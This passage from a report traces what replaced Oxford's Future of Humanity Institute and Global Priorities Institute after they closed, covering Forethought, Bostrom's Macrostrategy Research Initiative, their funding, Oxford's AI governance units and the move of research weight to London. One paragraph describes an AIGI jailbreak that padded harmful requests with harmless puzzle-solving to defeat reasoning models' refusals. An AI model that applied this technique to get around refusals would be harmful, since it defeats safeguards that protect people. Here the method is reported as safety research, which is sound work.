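To see why, suppose for illustration that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that a typical future in which it survives achieves a tenth of the value of the best possible outcome. The expected value is then 8% of the best. Guaranteeing survival would raise that only to 10%, while doubling the value of the futures in which humanity survives would raise it to 16%.

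The conclusion depends heavily on the second number. Someone who thinks survivors would probably achieve most of what is possible should still put survival first. The argument also assumes that people today can make lasting improvements to the distant future, which is harder to show than that they can prevent a war. Forethought's partial answer is to aim for what MacAskill calls "viatopia", a state of the world from which a very good future is likely, so that nobody has to design that future now.

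This work still falls within FHI's subject, because Bostrom's definition of existential risk already covers a future permanently stuck at a tenth of the value of the best possible one. Forethought has shifted attention to a part of that subject that it thinks most longtermists had neglected.

GPI's influence shows mainly in MacAskill's work. He still writes on moral theory, sometimes with former GPI colleagues such as Thornley. Forethought writes mostly for specialists in think tanks, companies and government, and publishes on its own website or as preprints, while GPI wrote for academics and hoped to found a field in universities.

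Kokotajlo's description therefore fits FHI's macrostrategy work well, but not the whole institute. No single body could easily replace FHI now. FHI wrote that AI labs, government agencies and nonprofits had taken up topics once pursued with difficulty at the edge of one philosophy department.

### Bostrom's new institute

The Macrostrategy Research Initiative was registered as a company before Oxford closed FHI. Companies House's official record of its officers, *Macrostrategy Research Initiative Limited*, lists Toby Newberry as a director from 7 August 2023. He is the only officer, and nobody has resigned. Since a British company must have a director from the day it forms, the company almost certainly formed that day, which confirms reports that it registered in August 2023.

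The university cleared Bostrom that month, some months before the Faculty announced that it would not renew FHI's contracts. FHI's staff had discussed leaving Oxford as a separate body, and a new company would have been a natural first step. It might equally have been a precaution, or a way to receive donations while the Faculty barred FHI from fundraising. Neither Newberry nor Bostrom is known to have explained why the company was created.

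The register gives Newberry's occupation as chief of staff, and Newberry had reportedly worked at FHI or GPI for a few years. Bostrom is not an officer of the company. His *Curriculum Vitae* of July 2025 gives his role as founder and principal researcher from 2024, the year his Oxford professorship ended. *Media resources and contact information* gives his title as director of research, a job title that carries no seat on the company's board. No other researcher is known to work for the Initiative. The CV gives contact details for an executive assistant, who may or may not be on the Initiative's payroll.

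The Initiative's location is unclear. Newberry's correspondence address is in London, but a director can use almost any address for official post. Bostrom's CV lists his address as St Cross College, Oxford, but dates his fellowship there to 2005–2014 and lists no current Oxford post. The address could be out of date or reflect an informal connection, so it is weak evidence that he works in Oxford and no evidence that the university employs him.

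Bostrom says he is currently thinking mostly about AI. His recent papers include "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host" (2024), which suggests that powerful beings elsewhere in the universe may have norms that matter for how people develop AI. He and Carl Shulman wrote a set of propositions on AI systems with moral status and political rights, though an early version dates from 2023, when Bostrom was still at FHI.

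Longterm Wiki, which keeps a copy of Nick Bostrom's home page, lists two more working papers. One proposes open global investment as a way of governing artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The other is on the optimal timing of superintelligence, a question close to the one in his 2003 paper on astronomical waste. The discussion forum LessWrong carried a link to the newer paper in February 2026.

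One philosopher with a little help could have produced all of this. Bostrom has continued his research, but there is no sign that he has rebuilt FHI or wants to.

### The Initiative's funding

The Initiative's known income is small. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a recommendation of $154,000 for it, followed by $170,000 in brackets. The money came from Jaan Tallinn, one of GovAI's donors, and went through Lightcone Infrastructure, an American charity.

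The Initiative probably received only the larger of the two figures, not their sum. The fund makes some grants before its evaluators finish, and the figure in brackets is this early grant. If it turns out larger than the final recommendation, the recipient keeps it and gets nothing more. The fund's 2024 totals confirm this. Early grants exceeded recommendations for seven organisations by about $847,000 altogether, which matches the $0.85 million in such extra spending that the fund reports.

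The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists an $80,000 award to the Initiative. The same rule applied, because the Initiative's early grant was larger than the $60,000 recommendation. This time the British company was to receive the money directly. The two awards total $250,000 over two years, enough for perhaps one or two salaries.

The Initiative reportedly received another $150,000 in January 2025, apparently from the Long-Term Future Fund, but the grant remains unconfirmed. It would have been large for the fund, which had given just under $35 million in more than 820 grants since 2017, or about $43,000 on average. In 2026 EA Funds announced that it was closing the fund. The replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, mainly aims to support new projects in technical AI safety and AI governance, and expects to make only a few grants on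 subjects such as digital minds. Bostrom's interests do not fit these priorities well, and his institute is no longer new.

### What independence changes

A project at Oxford needed the consent of both a donor and the Faculty, while a project at an independent body needs only the donor's. This difference explains most of what Forethought and the Initiative have gained by being outside the university, and some of what they risk.

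Speed is the clearest gain. In the first half of 2026 Forethought published 14 pieces that MacAskill wrote or co-wrote, including five on a single day in January. A philosophy journal can take a year or more over one article. How much speed matters depends on the timetable for AI. If AI systems are doing most AI research by 2030, a finding that appears in 2029 will be nearly useless, and Forethought lists being too slow among its most likely ways to fail. A one-year delay matters little if the transition takes 30 years, and being right is then more important than being fast.

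Hiring, which FHI and GPI both struggled with, is also simpler at Forethought. It grew from four founders to 14 staff without needing a faculty's approval, and it can employ a forecaster or a policy specialist without first deciding whether they are a philosopher.

Researchers' freedom to choose topics has changed less than one might expect, because FHI had already given its researchers much of it. Bostrom wrote about equally strange subjects there.

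In return, researchers lose some scrutiny. Forethought asks outsiders for comments and tries to maintain a culture of criticism among staff. But its authors can decide which comments to act on, while a journal's referee can hold up an article until the author deals with an objection. Serhat asked the sort of questions about the intelligence explosion paper that a referee might ask, but he could only post them under a fundraising appeal. GPI's researchers had to satisfy anonymous critics who might have no sympathy for longtermism. The people who evaluate independent bodies tend to come from the same small community as the researchers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once an administrator at FHI, was one of the 12 evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, when both Forethought and the Initiative received awards.

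Leaving a university doesn't always cause this loss, though. Bostrom had largely stopped writing for journals while he was still an Oxford professor. Apart from the forthcoming paper with Shulman, the latest journal article on his CV is from 2019.

Job security at the two Oxford institutes was already poor. Forethought launched with enough money for about a year, until March 2026, and later aimed for 18 months of funding while growing quickly. For a research fellow the loss of security is modest, but an associate professor such as MacAskill gave up considerably more. Academic standing is harder to replace, because neither Forethought nor the Macrostrategy Research Initiative can offer a doctorate, and a young philosopher who spends three years writing for Forethought's website may find it difficult to get a university job afterwards.

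Both bodies rely on a few funders, but the risk this creates is not the same for each. Forethought began with two wealthy donors and was looking for $1–2 million more. Around the end of 2025 it reported raising $5.2 million in 12 months from private donors and institutions, of which the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendation accounts for only $103,000. The total is roughly twice what GPI seems to have received from Open Philanthropy in a typical year near its end.

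Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, still has some influence over that money. Nanda wrote, without saying why, that it could not fund Forethought directly. But it assessed and endorsed the organisation and recommended it to other donors, as did the grant adviser Longview Philanthropy. If both changed their minds, Forethought might have fewer independent supporters than its list of donors suggests. The Initiative's position is weaker because Tallinn is its only confirmed funder.

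### Sandberg's advice on building another FHI

In his final report, Sandberg advises anyone who wants to start another FHI to work on important questions before they become fashionable, and to stay with them long enough to build up a body of work. For that reason he prefers long-term funding with few restrictions to a large sum. He also favours a mix of disciplines and the attention to university politics and management that he admits FHI lacked.

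Forethought follows much of this. It took up AI-enabled coups when the subject was neglected, and it has more formal management than FHI had at a similar size. Dalton is its director, and MacAskill, its most famous member, is a senior research fellow with no management title. FHI's idea of appointing a chief executive would have divided the work in a similar way. The Initiative also separates management from research, with Newberry as company director and Bostrom as principal researcher. Such an arrangement, which MacAskill and Bostrom now both have, might have helped FHI in its last years.

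Neither body has the long-term funding Sandberg recommends. The Initiative's grants are for general support, so Bostrom can presumably work on whatever he likes, but they cover only a year at a time. Forethought has far more money but still plans only a year or two ahead. FHI's researchers had more than ten years to develop their ideas before AI safety became popular. Forethought's founders might reply that ten-year grants are unnecessary if advanced AI arrives as soon as they expect.

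Neither body has to deal with university politics any more. In 2025 Forethought planned to write for specialists and leave policymakers to others, but it has since seen a need to reach people who can act on its research. It gave Stefan Torges the job of finding them, and his plans for 2026 included drafting policy proposals on coups.

The largest gap is in training. Sandberg especially regretted losing FHI's junior researchers. Forethought set out to hire people who already had excellent records, and the Initiative has no known junior researchers. Forethought said around the end of 2025 that extra donations would help it support visiting fellows.

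## What Oxford kept and what it lost

When Oxford closed FHI, it said that researchers elsewhere in the university would probably continue work in the field. By 2026 the work on AI had largely continued, but most work on the other subjects that FHI and GPI had studied had not. Most of the university's known research on risks from advanced AI now takes place in the Oxford Martin School and the Department of Engineering Science, outside the Faculty of Philosophy. In the city, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and Forethought are still in Trajan House, which has room for several more organisations.

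### Four university units

The four units below are the places to start looking for a successor to FHI or GPI inside the university. Their sizes come from the April 2026 staff list of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), the June list of the Technical Safety & Governance Lab (TSG Lab), the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Institute team* page from August, and the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026).

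| Unit | Started | Led by | Size in 2026 | Existential risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGI | Probably by 2023 | Robert Trager and Maike Osborne | 9 core staff, about 50 affiliates | Yes, from AI only |
| TSG Lab | Not known | Fazl Barez and Trager | 11 members | Partly, through AI safety |
| Institute for Ethics in AI | Announced in 2019 | Edward Harcourt | 16 academic staff | Only a few individuals |
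| Uehiro Oxford Institute | October 2024, succeeding a centre from 2003 | Roger Crisp | About 24 research staff, some part-time | No |

Five of the lab's 11 members are also on AIGI's list, so adding the two figures together would count them twice.

### Research on risks from AI

AIGI, the closest of the four to FHI, studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. The Oxford Martin School gives no launch date for AIGI but lists the announcement below news from about 2023. AIGI therefore probably began while FHI was still open, and Oxford did not create it as a replacement.

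Trager specializes in international relations. Osborne is a professor of machine learning who, as Michael Osborne, co-wrote the study claiming that automation threatened 47% of jobs. AIGI cautiously describes its aim as reducing "lasting risks from AI" (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *About* page). Osborne is blunter, calling AI "a real existential threat" in a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a funder (*Maike Osborne*).

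Some of AIGI's research would have suited FHI's AI governance team. Ben Harack, a doctoral student, led a report on how countries could check whether others were keeping to an international agreement on AI. The prospects for a treaty depend partly on such checks, because a government has little reason to limit its own AI systems if it can't tell whether its rivals are limiting theirs. In July 2025 AIGI also helped run a workshop in Shanghai where British, American and Chinese experts discussed early warning and emergency responses for disasters caused by AI.

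The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) also does technical work. In one set of experiments, its researchers padded harmful requests with long stretches of harmless puzzle-solving and gave them to models that reason at length before they answer. According to the *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025), the attack succeeded between 94% and 100% of the time on four models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Earlier studies had suggested that longer reasoning might make such models better at refusing dangerous requests, but these experiments show why it is risky to assume that more reasoning makes a model safer. The models tested are now old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

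Several people from FHI are connected to AIGI. Toby Ord was a senior researcher there in April 2026, so he had not left the university, whatever his role at Forethought. Sandberg also counts Osborne among FHI's staff. AIGI's affiliates include Janvi Ahuja, a doctoral student who models infectious diseases. AIGI's newsletter still listed FHI as one of her institutions in November 2025, 19 months after FHI closed.

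Allan Dafoe and Ben Garfinkel also have AIGI titles, although Dafoe works at DeepMind and Garfinkel runs GovAI in London. Trager leads GovAI's work on international governance, according to *Robert Trager* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative). GovAI therefore still has close links with the university it left in 2021. AIGI also looks larger than it is, because many of its affiliates work mostly for other organizations.

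Open Philanthropy has continued to fund Oxford since FHI closed. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025) records a grant of £4,251,555 over four years for a programme in technical AI governance, the engineering that AI rules depend on, such as ways to audit a model without exposing a company's secrets. The award came 11 months after FHI closed and four months before GPI did. At just over £1 million a year, it is smaller than the roughly £1.8 million a year that GPI seems to have received near its end. The grant suggests that Open Philanthropy's support for Oxford had shifted towards technical research on AI.

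AIGI can also make appointments that FHI found difficult. Two postdoctoral researchers who joined in 2025 had Oxford doctorates in mathematics and computer science, and another member of the core team is a legal researcher. Sandberg says the Martin School developed into a structure that spanned Oxford's faculties. FHI's senior staff had hoped to leave the Faculty of Philosophy but stay at Oxford, and AIGI's existence suggests that this was possible for a small group working on AI. It's much less certain that the Martin School would have wanted a 40-person institute whose research extended to alien civilisations.

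The TSG Lab, in the Department of Engineering Science, does much of AIGI's technical research. Barez, who leads it with Trager, has consulted for Anthropic and is affiliated with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Dr Fazl Barez*. In 2025 he taught a new course in the department on AI safety and alignment, which drew a larger audience than expected. FHI had earlier needed to persuade AI researchers that safety was a real science.

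Several established professors also take part in AIGI's technical programme, including Philip Torr, who works on computer vision and machine learning, and Alessandro Abate, who works on verification (proving that a system will behave as its designers intended). Safety is one of several interests for groups like theirs, so counting all their members as existential-risk researchers would be misleading.

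Oxford's larger plans for AI may also produce useful safety research, but that is not their purpose. In 2026 the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt became chair of AI@Oxford Research, which coordinates AI research across the university and prepares large funding bids. The university's examples of that research include drug development and ultrasound imaging (Cherwell's *Sir Nigel Shadbolt appointed Chair of AI@Oxford*). The Ellison Institute of Technology pays for a doctoral centre in the fundamentals of AI (EIT's *Doctoral Training Programmes*).

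### Ethics and the Faculty of Philosophy

The Institute for Ethics in AI mostly studies how AI affects people's rights and daily lives, including privacy, criminal justice, social care, and children's use of technology. It also contains the Human-Centered AI Lab, which Oxford announced soon after closing FHI. The lab's director, Philipp Koralus, studies reason, agency, and how AI could help people flourish, which are broad questions but not about whether humanity will survive.

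A few of the institute's members work on subjects closer to FHI's and GPI's. Emma Curran, a departmental lecturer, works on what we owe to people in the far future and published in GPI's working-paper series. Theodor Nenu studies the ethical and theoretical questions that artificial minds would raise. David Thorstad, formerly of GPI, returned to Oxford as a visiting fellow in the summer term of 2026.

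The Uehiro Oxford Institute has older ties with FHI. According to Sandberg, FHI developed for a long time "inside and alongside" its predecessor, the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, and the two shared Littlegate House until FHI moved out in 2021. The Uehiro institute is still there. Since taking its present form it has grown, mainly in practical ethics and moral psychology. The first three projects to win its internal research awards are about patients' autonomy, how insurers use predictive technology, and when people may choose to remain ignorant. None of the researchers traced from FHI or GPI is on its staff.

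Its closest connection with GPI is the Parfit Memorial Lecture, which is meant to encourage philosophers to work on global priorities research. In June 2025 Jacob Nebel of Princeton spoke on the "procreation asymmetry". Many people think it would be wrong to create a child who would have a miserable life, but see no similar duty to create one who would be happy. If they are right, the loss of happy future people is not in itself a reason to prevent extinction, and the argument from astronomical waste is much weaker. GPI was still open then, so it's unclear who will organise future lectures.

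Hilary Greaves is the Faculty's most important link with GPI. Rutgers University's late-2025 profile, *Hilary Greaves*, describes global prioritisation as her main research focus. She can supervise students and write papers on the subject, but she no longer has GPI's colleagues, workshops or working-paper series.

### Subjects without a university home

Oxford's clearest loss is macrostrategy, which compares all the major threats to humanity's future and looks for considerations that everyone has missed. No known unit at the university is now charged with either task. Forethought does similar work in the city, but it concentrates on AI and is not part of the university.

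Some of FHI's more speculative subjects are not known to have continued at Oxford either. Anders Sandberg took his Grand Futures research to Stockholm. FHI also helped found the study of whole brain emulation, which would copy the workings of a brain into software, and produced a roadmap for it in 2008. A workshop in Oxford reviewed progress in 2023, but nobody at the university is known to have taken over that work.

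The loss of biosecurity research is harder to judge. Oxford has many experts on infectious disease, and Ahuja's research covers the most dangerous pathogens. But AIGI deals only with AI, and the Uehiro institute's work on vaccines is about ethics and public trust. No group at Oxford is known to have taken over the FHI team's research on pandemics that could threaten civilisation.

GPI's philosophy has survived better at Oxford than its economics and psychology. Greaves and Curran still work on obligations to future people, and any philosopher in the Faculty can write about fanaticism without needing an institute. However, no economist from GPI is known to have kept an Oxford post, and Lucius Caviola took its work on the psychology of extinction and digital minds to Cambridge. GPI's research agendas are still online, but they are useful to students who already have a supervisor and don't help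 others find one.

Whether the university's prediction was right therefore depends largely on what it meant by "the field". AIGI is good evidence that research on AI risk would continue. But FHI was founded to study the various existential risks together, and Oxford no longer has a group that does so.

### Trajan House and the city

FHI and GPI were the university's two tenants in Trajan House, and both have gone. Effective Ventures originally ran the office, but CEA took over in August 2025, the month after GPI closed. *Trajan House - current goals and updates* (2026), by the office's manager, Asher Benter, describes the changes. CEA and Forethought are now the main tenants. The building also has desks for individuals from organisations including the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the grantmakers Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, and OAISI, a local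 AI safety group. A few people at desks do not amount to an Oxford office, so for most of these organisations, a presence in the building is weak evidence of how much work they do in the city.

GovAI, which moved to London in April 2025, is the only former Trajan House tenant known to have left Oxford. FHI and GPI closed rather than moving, though several of their researchers left the city. Our World in Data, which publishes research and statistics on global problems, has also left Trajan House, but Benter does not say when or whether it is still in Oxford.

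The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Operations Team*, an undated job advertisement, says that Trajan House could not meet demand and describes plans for a second office in central Oxford for 150 to 200 people. In April 2026, by contrast, Benter was looking for another three to five organisations to fill Trajan House.

In August 2025 the building housed the Oxford staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and around 50 people from other organisations, according to CEA's *Asher Benter*. The community there had numbered just over 80 when FHI and GPI were new to the building. Without a figure for CEA's Oxford staff, it's impossible to say whether the total has fallen, or by how much. The spare rooms show only that new tenants have not yet filled all the space the old ones left.

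Benter, who was advertising for tenants and so had reason to be optimistic, argues that the conditions behind Oxford's earlier successes remain, including its concentration of academics and its intellectual freedom. The academics are still in the city, but Trajan House no longer has a university institute among its tenants, so Forethought staff who want to talk to an Oxford philosopher over lunch now usually have to arrange it.

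CEA is trying to bring people in for shorter periods instead. It offers rooms to visiting teams and wants to host fellowships and bootcamps for groups of 10 to 50. It also invited people to Oxford in June 2026, after an effective altruism conference in London.

### How newcomers enter the field

FHI and GPI brought in newcomers through four main schemes. Of these, FHI's doctoral scholarships have the best replacement in AIGI's Technical AI Governance programme, which also leads to an Oxford DPhil. Seven students joined it in autumn 2025, close to the maximum of eight that FHI's large 2018 grant provided for.

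The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI)'s *Studentship Structure* describes two ways to apply for a studentship. Applicants can propose a project directly to the Department of Computer Science or the Department of Engineering Science, and successful ones get both a technical and a policy supervisor. Or they can apply to a doctoral centre for autonomous machines, where they spend a year on advanced courses before AIGI matches them with a project.

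The restriction is on subject matter. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Why TAIG* suggests topics that include controls on computing infrastructure, information security, technical standards, and methods for evaluating models. FHI supported students in law, medicine and zoology. Such students would struggle to enter through an engineering department, and a philosopher interested in extinction would need other funding.

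The funding may also be too short. Open Philanthropy's four-year grant dates from March 2025. A joint studentship advertised in the AIMS CDT's *Fully funded 4 year doctoral studentship* also lasts four years, so anyone who started that autumn or later would finish after the grant was due to end. The university may have set money aside to cover the gap, but it will need a new grant to keep admitting students at the same rate.

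The Future of Life Institute also pays doctoral students to work on preventing AI from causing an existential catastrophe, through fellowships described in its *Technical PhD Fellowships*. But the charity cannot award degrees, so its fellows still need a university place and a supervisor.

AIGI advertised at least two research jobs for people with doctorates in 2026. One, on AI and risk, offered a two-year contract and a salary of £49,119 to £58,265, according to the TSG Lab. The Global Priorities Institute's *Senior Research Fellow in Philosophy* (2021) advertised a four-year contract at the same university grade. The AIGI job pays more, though inflation accounts for much of the difference. Two years may be too short for a young academic to complete a difficult project and publish it in a journal.

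GPI's predoctoral posts in economics have no known replacement in Oxford. GPI paid people to learn the methods of economics while working on questions such as how growth affects the risk of extinction. A graduate can get similar training in an ordinary economics department, with good prospects of a doctoral place afterwards, but will usually have to work on a topic chosen by someone else.

GPI's summer fellowship has no direct successor in Oxford either. In April 2026 AIGI invited applications for a programme to train academic social scientists in AI, which may attract some of the same people. The fellowships that CEA hopes to host at Trajan House could also help fill the gap. But neither is likely to let fellows work on global priorities research alongside specialists in it, as GPI's did.

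The Research Scholars Programme is the hardest of the four to replace. It offered a university post and time to choose a subject, and did not require a doctorate. GovAI's fellowships now bring in far more people each year and suit those who want to change careers. Michael Bennett, for example, spent ten years as an academic political philosopher before he became a winter fellow there. But the fellowships last three months, are now in London, and lead to neither a degree nor a university post.

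Part-time and informal routes have also grown. Future Impact's *Meet our project leads!* lists Trager among the experienced researchers with whom newcomers can work on AI policy. Newcomers might learn a great deal from him about international agreements, but they are unlikely to get two years to decide whether AI is the right subject to study at all, the sort of question the Research Scholars Programme was meant to encourage.

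## Whether the weight moved from Oxford to London

Rough figures suggest that Oxford's share of the existential-risk and AI safety researchers in London, Oxford and Cambridge has fallen from a little under half in 2020 to about a ninth. However, only a few former FHI and GPI researchers are known to have gone to London, and most of the people doing this work there probably came from elsewhere.

### Four ways to measure weight

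A city's weight in a field could mean the number of its researchers, the number of its organisations, the money they have, or the influence of their work. A city can easily rank high on one of these measures and low on another.

In late 2021, Oxford had three organisations that worked mainly on existential risk or global priorities: FHI, GPI and GovAI. By 2026 it had lost all three but had three new ones: AIGI, the TSG Lab and Forethought. The number is the same, but the new organisations have fewer researchers and cover fewer subjects.

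A single shared office can add several organisations to a count of those in London. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a research centre, opened in September 2023. According to *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, it housed the research organisations Apollo Research and Leap Labs and three training programmes for people entering the field. Giving each of these the same weight as the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) would be misleading, because AISI has more than 100 technical staff.

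The funding evidence is mixed, because Open Philanthropy quickly increased its support for the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) while still funding Oxford. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records a grant of £1,268,000 to LISA in March 2025, up from £563,600 in the earlier grant (Open Philanthropy, *London Initiative for Safe AI*). That same month, Open Philanthropy gave Oxford £4.25 million for technical AI governance, more than three times as much as it gave LISA. The Oxford grant has to last four years, so the annual amounts may be similar.

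Government money favours London far more. BusinessCloud reported that AISI began with the promise of an initial £100 million, more than seven times the largest award FHI ever received. However, some of the institute's money goes to researchers elsewhere through its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. By February 2026, AISI and its partners had put together £27 million for the Alignment Project and chosen 60 projects to fund. Whether that money counts towards London depends on whether it is assigned to the funder's location or the researchers'.

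Commercial investment is a poor substitute for either figure. TechRound's *Is London Becoming the World's Next AI Capital?* reports that London took 71% of British AI investment over five years, and that London, Oxford and Cambridge together took 90%, which leaves 19% for Oxford and Cambridge. Nearly all of this money presumably went into ordinary AI businesses, and a five-year total doesn't show whether London's share was rising.

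Influence is the hardest to compare, because there is no obvious way to weigh a book against safety testing and policy advice. *Superintelligence* persuaded many people to take AI risk seriously in the first place, and people still read it, so Oxford's influence can outlast the institute that produced the book. AISI's influence comes from testing AI systems. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) describes four of its experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make a biological weapon, and calls the institute a model for other countries. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the think tank CEPA, says that Washington and Brussels both respect AISI, although it cannot impose decisions on governments or companies. In 2025 GovAI advised AI companies on their safety policies and lent staff to the British technology department and the OECD.

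Headcounts have problems too, but they at least use the same unit in all three cities.

### How growth can look like migration

Let O, L and C be the numbers of researchers in Oxford, London and Cambridge. Oxford's share of the three-city hub is then:

s = O / (O + L + C)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Oxford has 40 researchers, London 100 and Cambridge 20. Oxford's share is 40 out of 160, or 25%. If London grows to 260 and nobody leaves Oxford, the share falls to 12.5%. If ten people also move from Oxford to London, it falls to 9.4%.

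Three-quarters of Oxford's researchers are still there, and Oxford's percentage fell mostly because of London's growth.

How much of the fall London's growth caused depends on the order of events. If the ten people move before London grows, Oxford's share drops from 25% to 18.8% when they leave, and then to 9.4% as London expands. The move then accounts for 40% of the total fall, compared with 20% if the growth comes first. Both answers are valid, because each departure lowers Oxford's share more when the hub is small. With these numbers, growth accounts for between 60% and 80% of the fall.

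### What the surveys show

The effective altruism surveys have recorded how many respondents live in each of the three cities since before FHI closed. But they cover members of the movement, many of whom are not involved in research, so they are only weak evidence of where the researchers are.

The share of respondents living in London rose from 5.6% in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* to 6.7% in Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024*. By 2024, London had passed the San Francisco Bay Area to become the city with the most respondents. The rise may not reflect real growth because, as Elsey and Moss warn, a local organiser can change a city's share by urging people to fill in the survey.

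Even while FHI was open, far more survey respondents lived in London than in Oxford, with 134 in London and 44 in Oxford in one earlier round. Relative to population, however, Rethink Priorities found in its 2019 survey that Oxford and Cambridge had the most respondents. Blackpool came next, presumably because it had a hotel for effective altruists, so a small place can rank high on this measure with few respondents.

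Oxford's members were also unusually committed. In 2020, the city had the highest share of respondents working in academia and at effective altruism charities. In 2024, 72% of Oxford respondents put themselves in the top category of engagement, compared with 49% in London. A count of members would therefore have understated Oxford's importance both before and around the time FHI closed.

### Counting the researchers

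In spring 2026 a researcher working for MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, tried to find the headcount and spending of every organisation in the field. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes* (2026) describes the project and says that MATS will probably publish a formal report later in the year. That report may give a better count, but for now the totals have to come from staff lists, supplemented by rough estimates.

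| City | Employer | About 2020 | 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | FHI | 40 | Closed |
| Oxford | GPI | 15 | Closed |
| Oxford | AIGI and TSG Lab | Not counted | 15 |
| Oxford | Forethought | Not yet founded | 9 |
| Oxford | Hilary Greaves and Emma Curran | Not counted separately | 2 |
| London | AISI | Not yet founded | 100 |
| London | Google DeepMind, safety and governance only | 40 (assumed) | 40 (rough estimate) |
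| London | Apollo Research | Not yet founded | 19 (rough estimate) |
| London | GovAI | Part of FHI | 17 |
| Cambridge | All employers | 25 (assumed) | 25 (rough estimate) |

Oxford's total falls from 55 to 26, while London's rises from 40 to 176. Oxford's share of the hub falls from 46% to 11%.

The 2020 share is the less reliable of the two. No good count exists of London or Cambridge researchers for that year, so the table assumes that DeepMind's safety staff and the Cambridge groups were as large then as they are now. They were probably smaller, which would put Oxford's share above 46%. But the Oxford count may be too high, because FHI's 40 staff included administrators and the GPI figure dates from late 2021.

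The Cambridge estimate covers the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the relevant part of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and a technical AI safety group. It could easily be wrong by ten or more people, but Cambridge is so much smaller than London that an error of this size barely changes the recent result. Oxford's share would be 12% with 15 researchers in Cambridge and 11% with 35.

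The choice of whom to count in London and Oxford matters more. The count for AISI comes from its own statement that it has over 100 technical staff, some of whom may work in its San Francisco office. Not all of them study existential risk. In February 2026, for example, AISI announced a partnership on the security of AI voices. Counting only half of its technical staff would raise Oxford's share to 15%. GovAI had 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025, but the table includes only its research team, which grew from 11 to 17 that year.

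Some omissions make London look smaller than it is. The table leaves out LISA's independent researchers and several small non-profits. It also leaves out OpenAI's London office, because the staff there mostly develop new models. The office had 30 researchers in February 2026, according to *OpenAI to Establish Its Largest International Research Hub in London* (Bowden, 2026).

The table also leaves out AIGI's 50 or so affiliates. Including them all would raise Oxford's share to 27%, but many have their main jobs elsewhere, at least two in London. There is a stronger case for counting Oxford's computer science and engineering professors who do some safety research, and a generous count would include part of their time. Even then, Oxford's share would probably still be far below its 2020 level.

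On these figures, London's new employers, AISI and Apollo, account for about one-third to two-thirds of the fall, depending again on the order of events. Oxford's losses and GovAI's move account for the rest. The number of these researchers in Oxford has itself fallen by about half since 2020.

About four-fifths of London's 176 researchers work for the government or Google DeepMind. Of their employers, only GovAI and Apollo are independent. British research on AI risk has largely moved out of the university, but mostly into institutions less independent than GovAI or Forethought.

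### Who moved from Oxford to London

Four explanations could each account for part of these changes. Some researchers may have moved from Oxford to London, some may have left the university but stayed in Oxford, and others may have gone abroad or joined AI companies. London employers may also have hired people who had never worked in Oxford. These explanations can overlap, as with Dafoe, who left FHI for an AI company whose main office is in London.

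GovAI is the best evidence that people moved to London. It had about 30 full-time staff shortly before its move in 2025, and at least some of them must have moved house or started to commute. But most of them had joined GovAI after it left the university, so they had never been on FHI's payroll and were not leaving the university when GovAI moved.

There is much less information about individuals. Later employers are known for 16 former researchers and leaders of FHI and GPI. Three of them work for London employers, and all three came from FHI's AI governance team. One of the three, Jade Leung, did not go straight from Oxford to AISI, which says she previously led the governance team at OpenAI.

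AISI has recruited from the wider university. An older description of its technical staff mentioned senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at all three, but neither is among the staff traced from FHI or GPI. A university as large as Oxford would have lost some people to a well-funded government institute 60 miles away even if FHI and GPI had stayed open.

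### Who stayed in Oxford or went abroad

GovAI also provides the strongest evidence that people left the university but stayed in the city, since it was an independent body in Oxford from 2021 to 2025. Counting university posts would therefore date its move to London to 2021, four years too early.

Four of the 16 people with known employers were last known to work for organisations in Oxford. Greaves and Toby Ord have university posts, and William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse went to Forethought. This explanation therefore fits only two people, although one of them is probably GPI's best-known philosopher.

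Five of the 16 went abroad, more than went to London. Four of the five were GPI philosophers, so global priorities research did not follow AI governance to London. Philosophers go where universities offer them jobs, and the new London organisations mostly want people who can test AI systems or advise on policy.

AI companies may have hired many more people than the list of 16 suggests. Dafoe is the only person on it at a large AI company, but the dozens of former FHI people Ough mentions may include others. The evidence doesn't show how many of them went to companies in California and how many to DeepMind in London, so it is hard to distinguish a move to AI companies from a move to London.

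### Whom London hired instead

Oxford had too few staff to account for London's growth. FHI had around 40 staff at its peak, and 25 different researchers appear on GPI's two known staff lists. Even if all of these people, about 65 in total, had moved to London, they would make up less than half of the 136 researchers London gained, and many are known to have gone elsewhere.

That calculation is the best reason to believe that most of London's hires came from outside the two institutes. It does not require tracing each person's career, which is impossible for most of the junior staff. It also allows for a fairly large error in the London total. Even if London had gained only 100 researchers, at least a third would have had to come from elsewhere.

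AISI's growth is the clearest example. It had 30 staff in all when it announced its San Francisco office, about a year after it was founded, and more than 100 technical staff by 2026. The Star describes its staff as alumni of OpenAI and Google. Leung is the only person traced from FHI or GPI who works there. There may be others, since staff lists and newspaper profiles tend to cover only senior people, but there would have to be a great many to account for much of the growth.

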